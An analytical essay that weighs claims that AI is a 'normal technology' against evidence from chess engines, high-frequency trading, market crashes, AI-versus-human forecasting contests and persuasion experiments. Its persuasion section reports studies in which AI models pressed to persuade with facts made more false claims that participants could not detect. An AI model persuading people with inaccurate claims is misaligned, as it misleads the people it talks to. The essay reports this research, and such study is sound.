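Someone who loses to such a program loses because the network evaluates positions better, not because it calculates faster. The human player has probably considered more possible continuations than the network, which searches none.

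That judgement did come from an enormous amount of fast calculation beforehand. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It spent about 40 milliseconds on each move, so a game lasted a few seconds, and 5,000 chips played at once. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need about 15,000 years to play as many. Speed was essential, though more in practice before the match than at the board, and much of that speed came from many machines working side by side.

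The board game Go shows that speed achieves little without good judgement. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, explains that nobody managed to write good rules by hand for evaluating Go positions, although this had worked well for chess. Strong Go programs had to learn evaluation, first from records of human games and later by playing against themselves.

Speed still matters in chess, too. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 engine rating list with Stockfish at 3652 points and Leela at 3444. Stockfish now uses a neural network to evaluate positions, but it has kept most of its classical search, and its designers chose a kind of network that runs very quickly. Both engines now use learned evaluation, and the one with the traditional fast search is rated higher.

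Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore only partly right to attribute machines' advantage at chess to human slowness. A machine can also outclass people because it developed better judgement by practising quickly. Fast practice is possible even in some tasks that don't require fast play, and more tasks may allow the former than require the latter.

### When the human stopped helping

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov began to promote what is often called centaur chess, in which each side is a person working with an engine. For some years the person clearly helped. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Engines of that period still evaluated some long-term plans and blocked positions incorrectly,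 and the amateurs were skilled at comparing the engines' suggestions and choosing which positions to examine more deeply.

The human contribution to human-machine chess teams did not last. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, says the human became "useless" around 2013, though Kasparov kept defending these teams until at least 2017. The post gives no data for its date, and the change was probably gradual, but few people now dispute that it happened.

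A human partner can stop adding value as a chess engine improves, even if the human gets no worse. Suppose an engine makes 20 serious mistakes in 1,000 moves. Its partner corrects half of them, but also wrongly overrules one in a hundred of its good moves. The partner fixes 10 moves and spoils about 10, so the team plays no better than the engine alone. If a newer engine makes only one serious mistake in 1,000 moves, the same partner fixes half a move on average and still spoils about 10, so the best policy is to accept every move the engine suggests.

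The partner who does so won't lose to the engine. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main international federation permits engines, nearly all top games now end in draws. This fits a common belief, which Silver and colleagues mention, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Games between an engine and a person with the same engine could therefore keep ending in draws after the person has stopped contributing anything. Anyone who judges AI in other fields against a human with tools needs to check what the human adds, as well as who wins.

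*AI is not normal technology* treats experts' repeated underestimation of chess computers as a warning. In 1978 David Levy, a strong player, won a ten-year bet that no computer would beat him, and in 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. The post argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are making the same mistake when they treat a person with AI as the relevant unit, and that their argument will fail for language models as it did for chess.

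The post also offers two cases that have little to do with speed. According to the post, people had levelled off at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI systems have proved mathematical results that people had worked on for years. The protein case is stronger than the post makes it sound, because the researchers whom AlphaFold overtook were already tool-augmented humans, with software of their own. Both cases are good evidence against the idea that machines far outperform people only where speed is the obstacle. They are much weaker evidence about messy work, because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and a proof checker can test a proof.

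Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that chess is special because AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out the exact result of any move and score every finished game without error. Nobody can simulate a city street or a labour market that accurately. Second Thoughts gives the example of driverless Waymo cars that crowded into a car park and honked at each other through the night, a kind of problem that tends to appear only once the cars are in use. People who expect faster progress reply that an AI trained to a superhuman level in a field with quick feedback, such as programming, might pick up general skills that carry over to other fields with little practice there. Chess can't settle that question, because a chess engine's skill does not carry over to anything else.

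The history supports a more limited warning, that a field in which people with tools still beat machines may be partway through the same change as chess. If the post's date is about right, people with engines still added something for about sixteen years after the best unaided player had lost, and then stopped. But the human contribution could last much longer in a field that has little room for improvement, or where feedback is too slow for machines to practise on.

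### A race worth two pounds

In *How AI Will Change Democracy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) argues that computers are better at chess because they use more sophisticated strategies, whereas the trouble with AIs that trade stocks is that they are faster than people, not that they are better. His point about speed is almost literally true of one kind of trading.

Suppose a trading firm has a standing offer on the London Stock Exchange to sell 400 shares at £10.00 each. Prices then jump in a related market, such as index futures in Chicago, and everyone's computers work out that the share is now worth £10.005. The firm sends a message to cancel its outdated offer, while five rivals send messages to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's message arrives before the cancellation, the rival gains half a penny on each share,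 £2 in all, at the firm's expense. When all six are equally fast, the firm's cancellation arrives first only one time in six.

Thinking harder would not help any of the firms, because they all know the new price. They are in a latency race (latency is the delay before a message arrives). If the winner took 10 microseconds and the runner-up 20, the runner-up would get nothing. If both were a thousand times slower, the same firm would still win the £2.

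*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures how common such races are, using 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London exchange. The messages cover 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015 and the 350 largest British companies. Earlier researchers had worked mostly with records of successful orders, which don't show who lost a race. The new data included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the researchers could identify the losers too.

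A typical company among the largest 100 had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, which is at least 25,000 times as long. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's and won because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

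An average race was worth only about £2, nine in ten were worth no more than about £7, and in about a fifth the winner was losing money one second later. But races made up 22% of trading in the largest companies. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure depends on other markets behaving like London's, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. The races cost investors about 0.005% of the value traded. That is too little for most households to notice, though the researchers calculate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper by their main measure of its cost.

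Much other automated trading depends on prediction. Share prices are among the least predictable things people study, which limits how accurate any forecast can be, but even a very small advantage can be worth a lot to a firm that can use it often enough. The study quotes Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, who said that his firm was right 50.75% of the time and that "you can make billions that way".

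The races also expose a weakness in the argument that most tasks do not require superhuman speed, because the speed a task requires can depend on how fast competitors are. As late as the 1990s, people on trading floors handled most financial trades, and nobody needed to react within a microsecond. That need arose because competitors became faster. A decade before the study, firms measured the speed race in thousandths of a second, and by 2021 they measured it in millionths and even billionths.

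In drug research, by contrast, faster analysis does little for patients while the trial is the bottleneck. But if two laboratories are racing for the same patent, finishing a day earlier may win it, even though patients hardly benefit from the extra day. When the reward goes to whoever is first, relative speed determines who gets it, whereas absolute speed determines how soon the job gets done. Chess is also a contest, but the clock allots each player thinking time, so a player gains nothing by moving a microsecond sooner.

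The value of speed in trading also depends on rules that people can change. Budish and two other economists had earlier proposed that exchanges collect the orders that arrive within a short interval and process them together in an auction. The firm in the example would then have time to cancel, and rivals who still wanted the shares would have to compete on price. This kind of reform requires someone with authority over all the competitors. Regulators have that authority over stock exchanges, but rival states and criminal hackers don't answer to any common rule-maker.

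### Who controls the fast systems

Narayanan and Kapoor give the nuclear reactor as an example of people keeping control of fast automatic tools, and at first it fits the claim well. A reactor's protection system compares measurements such as neutron levels, temperature and pressure with fixed limits. If enough independent sensors measure a value beyond a limit, the system inserts the control rods within seconds, without human approval.

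At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault. The fuel kept producing heat, however, and over the next few hours the operators, misled by a stuck valve and confusing instruments, cut back the emergency cooling until part of the core melted. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had switched off several automatic protections before a test, and a design flaw in the shutdown system briefly increased the reactor's power when they used it. In both accidents, people controlled the overall system and used that control badly. Automatic shutdown solved the problem of speed, but the operators still needed to understand what the reactor was doing.

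Markets are a harder test because many separate fast systems react to one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, then regained most of the sudden drop within minutes. A joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the start to one large investor's program for selling 75,000 index futures. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Other researchers have disputed how much the program mattered, but the report's account shows how simple automatic rules can combine to cause a crash nobody intended.

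An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped the fall by halting trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and futures prices began to recover. No person could have judged the situation and intervened as quickly. People responded more slowly. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and over the next few years regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares and lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the revised market-wide breakers stopped American share trading for 15 minutes on each of four days.

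This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. People chose the thresholds in advance, machines applied them, and people revised them afterwards. This arrangement works partly because a price is a single number that everyone can see, and because a short pause in trading usually does little harm. But on 24 August 2015, more than 1,200 halts in individual shares and funds made it difficult to price funds that held many of those shares. That problem was much smaller than the flash crash.

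The trading firm Knight Capital had people in charge but no adequate circuit breaker of its own. According to the SEC's later order, a technician failed to install new software on one of Knight's eight servers before trading began on 1 August 2012. That server still held an old, unused program, which the new system accidentally activated and which kept sending orders that had already been filled. Knight's computers had emailed staff 97 times about the error before the market opened, but nobody had set the emails up as alarms or acted on them. Trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which spread the problem to all eight. In 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million. Staff could have disconnected the system at any time, but they spent those minutes trying to work out what it was doing.

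## Forecasting world events

Forecasting gives the clearest test of the normal-technology view, because several organisations measure how accurate AI and human forecasters are. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. At the time, the best AI systems were well behind professional forecasters. By the summer of 2026 they had roughly caught up, and the dispute is now about whether they will become much better than the professionals.

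### What would refute the prediction

An AI system would refute the prediction by beating a team of trained forecasters on questions about elections, wars or treaties, season after season. The team would have to be free to discuss the questions, revise its estimates and use basic software, such as a program that averages its members' answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large a lead would be meaningful, but past results offer a comparison. In early 2025, professional forecasters beat AI by about as much as a forecast of 80% for the outcome that happens beats a forecast of 67%. Few people would call that trivial, so an AI lead of the same size would be meaningful. A lead of one or two percentage points probably would not be.

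The prediction is harder to confirm because it has no end date. The best evidence would be several years in which AI stayed level with good teams at forecasting while improving quickly at other things.

### How an AI forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that leads them through a research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes one of the most successful, built by the company Cassi AI. The system first splits a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. It collects recent news and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model compares their reasoning and produces a final probability.

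AI forecasting systems can research a question quickly and run several copies of a model at once. When Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's system for Astral Codex Ten, he asked how likely America's rate of respiratory infections was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter post by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster considers speed AI's main advantage. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas a fast system can look up how often similar things happened before.

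Forecasting systems can get many estimates by running copies of a model. Metaculus runs simple bots that ask one model the same question five times and combine the answers. More complex systems use models from different companies, in the hope that the models will make different mistakes.

As a last step, some developers recalibrate the result using a record of past forecasts and a little arithmetic. For example, if a system's 80% forecasts come true 89% of the time, its developer can raise the odds to the power of 1.5, which turns 4 to 1 (80%) into 8 to 1 (about 89%). Developers disagree about whether this helps, because a correction that fits last season's questions may not fit the next season's.

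Speed also helps with practice. A person who knows who won an election can't forget it, but a developer can show a model trained before the election only the news available then and see what it predicts. The developer can then change the instructions and rerun the test. This avoids some of the feedback delay that seems to rule out AlphaZero-style practice in forecasting, although nobody can find out how history would have gone if something had been different.

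Such backtests easily go wrong, because a search engine may return a page updated after the event, so live tournaments are better evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored slightly better than superforecasters on old questions, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. Their only live test covered 64 markets, which they admitted was too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. Another system, in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, matched the superforecasters on old questions.

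Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, published in September 2026, offers some evidence about which advantages help AI forecasters. Metaculus ran eight models both normally and with more reasoning, and all eight forecast better with more reasoning. Adding more bots also helped, but the gains stopped sooner. The best single bot trailed a team of professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Many developers named research quality as the bottleneck.

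### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a computer generates the other half from databases covering subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict.

In October 2025, AI still forecast less accurately than superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the Institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

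In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall that month, scoring 69.3 out of 100, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by the forecasting-model developer Lightning Rod Labs. But if the AI system Cassi were equally accurate, chance would still produce a deficit at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. Such a test can easily fail to detect that a forecaster is slightly worse, and the Institute said its results pointed to parity more than to an AI lead.

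Cassi moved ahead on the market questions, which the Institute considers closer to human forecasting because they often require judgement about one-off events. The size of the lead is easiest to see in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum writer who published his method and code. On 11 August Cassi had 76.6 points on these questions and the superforecasters had 75.6. In Brier terms, Cassi beat the market price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173. The difference of 0.0047 is about what a perfect forecaster would lose by misstating every probability by 7 percentage points. A gap that size would matter to somebody who makes thousands of bets, but Cassi's margin of error is several times larger than the gap.

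The comparison is also indirect. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered a single set of questions in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. AI systems have answered different questions, up to about 3,000. To compare the two, the Institute subtracts the market's error on each question, assuming that this error shows how hard the question was. Dominus found that forecasters in general do best relative to the market when its price is least certain, so the mix of questions could distort the comparison. When he corrected for this, the superforecasters' score barely changed.

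Both human and AI forecasters see the market price before they answer a market question. ForecastBench tested its own simple models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored about 71. Of 527 entries with enough market questions to analyse, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to showing that they could beat it, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. Much of what looks like forecasting skill on the market questions therefore comes from other people's forecasts.

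Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects to the whole comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise forecasts as news arrives. Experiments by the Good Judgment Project, the research programme from which the company grew, found that teams consistently beat individuals. The company also argues that many market questions are a poor test of geopolitical judgement, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.

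These objections are largely right, even though Good Judgment has a product to protect. But the superforecasters also have an advantage that the firm doesn't mention. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 report noted that their score comes from the median forecast of a crowd, which usually beats most of its members, while the models at the time competed individually. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least remove the two-year gap.

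### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus comes closer to testing what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. It chooses its professional forecasters, or Pros, for their past accuracy and clear explanations. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, without access to the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, to avoid choosing bots that had merely been lucky against the Pros. It then compared the two teams' median forecasts, or their average forecasts for questions about quantities.

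If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the Pros put at 80%, if the gap were the same on every question.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% range | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 80% |
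|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 80% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the range beside it follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be due to chance, though some of it may reflect different questions. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027, and the bots drew level more than a year before that date.

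Neither tournament shows the bots ahead of the Pros. The spring result is a fairly strong test of the prediction because it makes a bot lead of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. A lead of that size would mean giving 82% where the Pros gave 80%. The summer result has a wider range and is compatible with a bot lead of 6 points, or 85% against 80%, so only the spring result comes close to ruling out a lead large enough to matter.

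In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers, such as the average price of petrol, and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. This would be consistent with the bots having an advantage in collecting data, but the samples are too small for a firm conclusion.

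People do better against bots when ranked individually than when compared as teams. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. Rankings of many individuals depend more on luck, but the bots clearly rely on combining their forecasts to keep up.

The questions still match the prediction only loosely. They cover technology, sport, business and climate as well as elections and geopolitics, and one was about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A system could narrow its gap with the Pros by tracking company reports while remaining worse than them at judging whether a ceasefire will hold.

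### The Metaculus Cup

The result that attracted most attention came from a different competition, the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that Metaculus describes as its most popular one for people. Bots can enter but can't win prizes. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places and Preseen's AI had come third.

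The human entrants were volunteers competing as individuals. There were hundreds of entrants in total, according to the Hindustan Times. Some of the humans were very good forecasters, and beating all of them is impressive, but Metaculus had not assembled or trained them as a team.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, roughly half as many as the Pros and bots shared in spring, so luck affects the result more. Companies can also enter several systems, which raises the chance that one of them does unusually well. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches, even though its author works for one of the competitors. In the same summer that AI took the top two places in the Cup, four Pros outscored every bot in the tournament that Metaculus designed to compare Pros with bots.

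The topics were also mixed. The Hindustan Times mentions one question on whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, mentions others on the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers.

AI developers have also made money by betting. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, the sixth-best return in the site's history. FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September. These profits are good evidence that AI helped find mispriced bets but weak evidence about average accuracy, because bettors choose which questions to answer and the public hears more about the winners. Speed also helps bettors directly, as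 it does share traders, because someone who reads the news a minute before everyone else can profit without being any better at predicting what comes next.

### Whether people are near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on there being little room to improve on the best human teams. The ForecastBench figures roughly show how much each step up has added. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. On the superforecasters' 57 market questions, the market price scored 0.1003 and the superforecasters scored 0.0830. The market cut the error by about 0.15 from the 50% baseline, and the superforecasters cut it by a further 0.017. Cassi's lead, measured on other questions, would cut it by about 0.005 more.

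One would expect the steps to shrink near a limit, but also if each forecaster starts from the previous one's answer and adjusts it slightly. Everyone on ForecastBench sees the market price for these questions, so its figures can't show how well an AI that started from different evidence might do. The superforecasters did improve on the market, which shows that a price reflecting many traders' views can still be some way from the limit.

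A simple identity offers another check. If two forecasters give probabilities a and b, the Brier score of their average is better than the average of their two scores by

(a − b)² / 4

whatever happens. Two forecasters who had the same information and had both reached the limit would therefore have to agree. The Pros and the bots sometimes disagreed, since each side won some questions by a clear margin, so either they had different information or at least one of them had room to improve. But the guaranteed gain is small. If two equally good teams differ by 10 percentage points on every question, averaging their answers improves the score by only 0.0025. Better evidence could improve it by far more, and the formula can't say how much of that evidence exists.

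The length of the forecast matters too, because almost everyone does well the day before an event and almost nobody does ten years ahead. In 2015 Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Judging forecasters only on the last 60 days would have missed much of the value of the superforecasters' skill.

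The Metaculus tournaments have this weakness, since their questions resolve within a few months. The best systems may match the Pros over three months but be well ahead or well behind over a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a longer test, of people only. Superforecasters did no better overall than subject experts on 38 questions answered in 2022 and resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting skill may stop helping much beyond a couple of years, or the experts' knowledge may have made up for weaker forecasting skill.

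### The dispute over the result

In November 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as examples. There is good evidence that they equal the best people, but the claim that they beat them rests mainly on a contest between volunteers and a small lead over a sample of human forecasts that was two years old. The professional teams at Metaculus were still slightly ahead in the latest results.

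The prediction has not failed yet, but it is more likely to fail than it was in mid-2025, because a 20-point gap closed within a year and the models are still improving. If the bots' score stays near zero for another two or three years, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about a limit that most of their critics expected AI to pass. A score of 10 or more on political questions would prove them wrong. They made an allowance for human miscalibration, but it would save the prediction only if recalibrating the Pros' forecasts removed most of the gap.

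The best human forecasters already use AI to search for information and check their reasoning. A team with a leading AI forecaster has much more than the simple tools in the original prediction, and it could always match the AI by submitting the AI's answer.

It is more useful to ask what people add to a human-AI team than whether the team wins, and that question was eventually answered in centaur chess. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work and says it has not found language models that match its superforecasters there, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters were more confident of the September 2025 rate cut than either the market or the AI. But the test covers about fifteen decisions at most, because it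 began with November 2024 and the Federal Reserve sets rates only eight times a year.

People may keep an advantage over AI longest on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a market crash. Decision-makers often want answers to these questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at them about a year earlier, and that experts he spoke to still thought it was behind the top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also hard to practise, because if the condition never comes true, the forecast can't be scored and even a fast system learns nothing from it.

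## Persuading people

Researchers get feedback faster in persuasion than in forecasting, because they can measure within minutes whether a conversation changed somebody's mind. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Experiments have multiplied since then, but most of them test easier kinds of persuasion.

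### What a test would need

Persuasion counts here only if it gets a person to do something that leaves them worse off by their own standards. Somebody who changes their mind about rent controls has not yet acted. Somebody who gives a pound to charity has lost a pound, but may be glad to have given it. Somebody who sends their savings to a fraudster meets both conditions, even though they believe at the time that they are making a good investment. Deception therefore counts, and is probably the usual way of getting people to harm themselves.

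According to the essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, tests in which participants have little or nothing at stake don't measure this, and it is doubtful that they have clear implications for safety. A full test would also need trained people on the human side, ideally with the tools they would use at work.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the strongest human opponents so far, in four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table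 shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with an AI chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top scorers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
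| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts | about 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and the best of them could win £1,000. The researchers then coached them by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI they faced in that round still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers estimated each human persuader's results separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

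Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), some studies found AI at least as persuasive as people while others found it less so, and much of the variation came from differences in context.

These results don't show that AI beats humans who use tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared answers or forward whatever an AI suggested. The interesting question would then be what the person adds, as it is in chess.

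### How much of the lead comes from speed

In the first experiment, an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the AI was held to human pace, writing about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a measured difference of 0.0 points (95% range from −1.7 to 1.6).

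This is good evidence against the speed claim in a field that Narayanan and Kapoor chose as an example. It also gives some support to their ceiling claim, because the AI argued no better than well-prepared experts at the same pace and length. Those experts may be close to the limit of what anyone can do with 55 words at a time, but they are much further from the limit of what is possible in a longer and faster conversation.

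The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which of them mattered. If the cause was length, a person with a folder of prepared 300-word answers might win back much of the lead without thinking any faster. The slowed AI also kept some advantage over the debaters as they were before coaching. It fell 4.2 points short of the full-speed AI and they fell 6.0 points short, which suggests a gap of about 2 points, though this comparison is rough because it combines two rounds of the experiment.

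The researchers think speed makes the AI more persuasive by letting it present more facts. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

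The debaters' figures fit this explanation less well. Coaching raised their count by about 1.6 factual claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. The slowed AI, matched to them on time and length, made more than twice as many but persuaded people no better. The experiment did not test the explanation directly, which would require giving different groups the same number of claims at different speeds.

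Even if speed does help, the benefit is limited by how fast people read. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, in 6.5 replies of 294 words each. A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute, so reading those replies would take eight minutes, more than half of a 14-minute conversation. An AI that wrote a thousand times faster would gain nothing, because the reader couldn't keep up.

The idea that facts drive persuasion comes mostly from a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It compared ways of making an AI more persuasive, testing 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI beats people, and it didn't try to hold time or length equal. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models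 told only to be persuasive. They also did better than models told to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. On average, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. In the later experiment, the step from 12 claims to 37 added only about 0.17 points per claim, so the benefit of each extra fact may shrink.

The 2025 study also used computing power in a way that no human debater could copy mid-conversation. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading AI made repeated attempts, drafting at least 12 replies, and used this model as an imperfect verifier to send the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models with only basic training, but about 0.6 for commercial ones. The researchers suspect that a commercial model's drafts resemble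 one another, so choosing among them helps less.

### What happened to accuracy

In the 2025 study, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Fact-checkers, mostly automated, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, that share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were wrong, compared with 16% on average.

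The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it said more false things but persuaded people no better. More likely, a model that has to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts including false ones.

The audience did little to correct this. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had lied (0.05). The models varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, but participants could not tell which ones. A persuader who writes quickly and carelessly therefore faces almost no penalty within a single conversation.

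### How large the effects are and how long they last

A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is large for one short conversation. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human groups. Skilled people were therefore far from the best achievable result at changing the opinions someone expresses at the end of a text chat.

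Most of the persuasive effect fades. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study retained about 40% of the initial change. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters more for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

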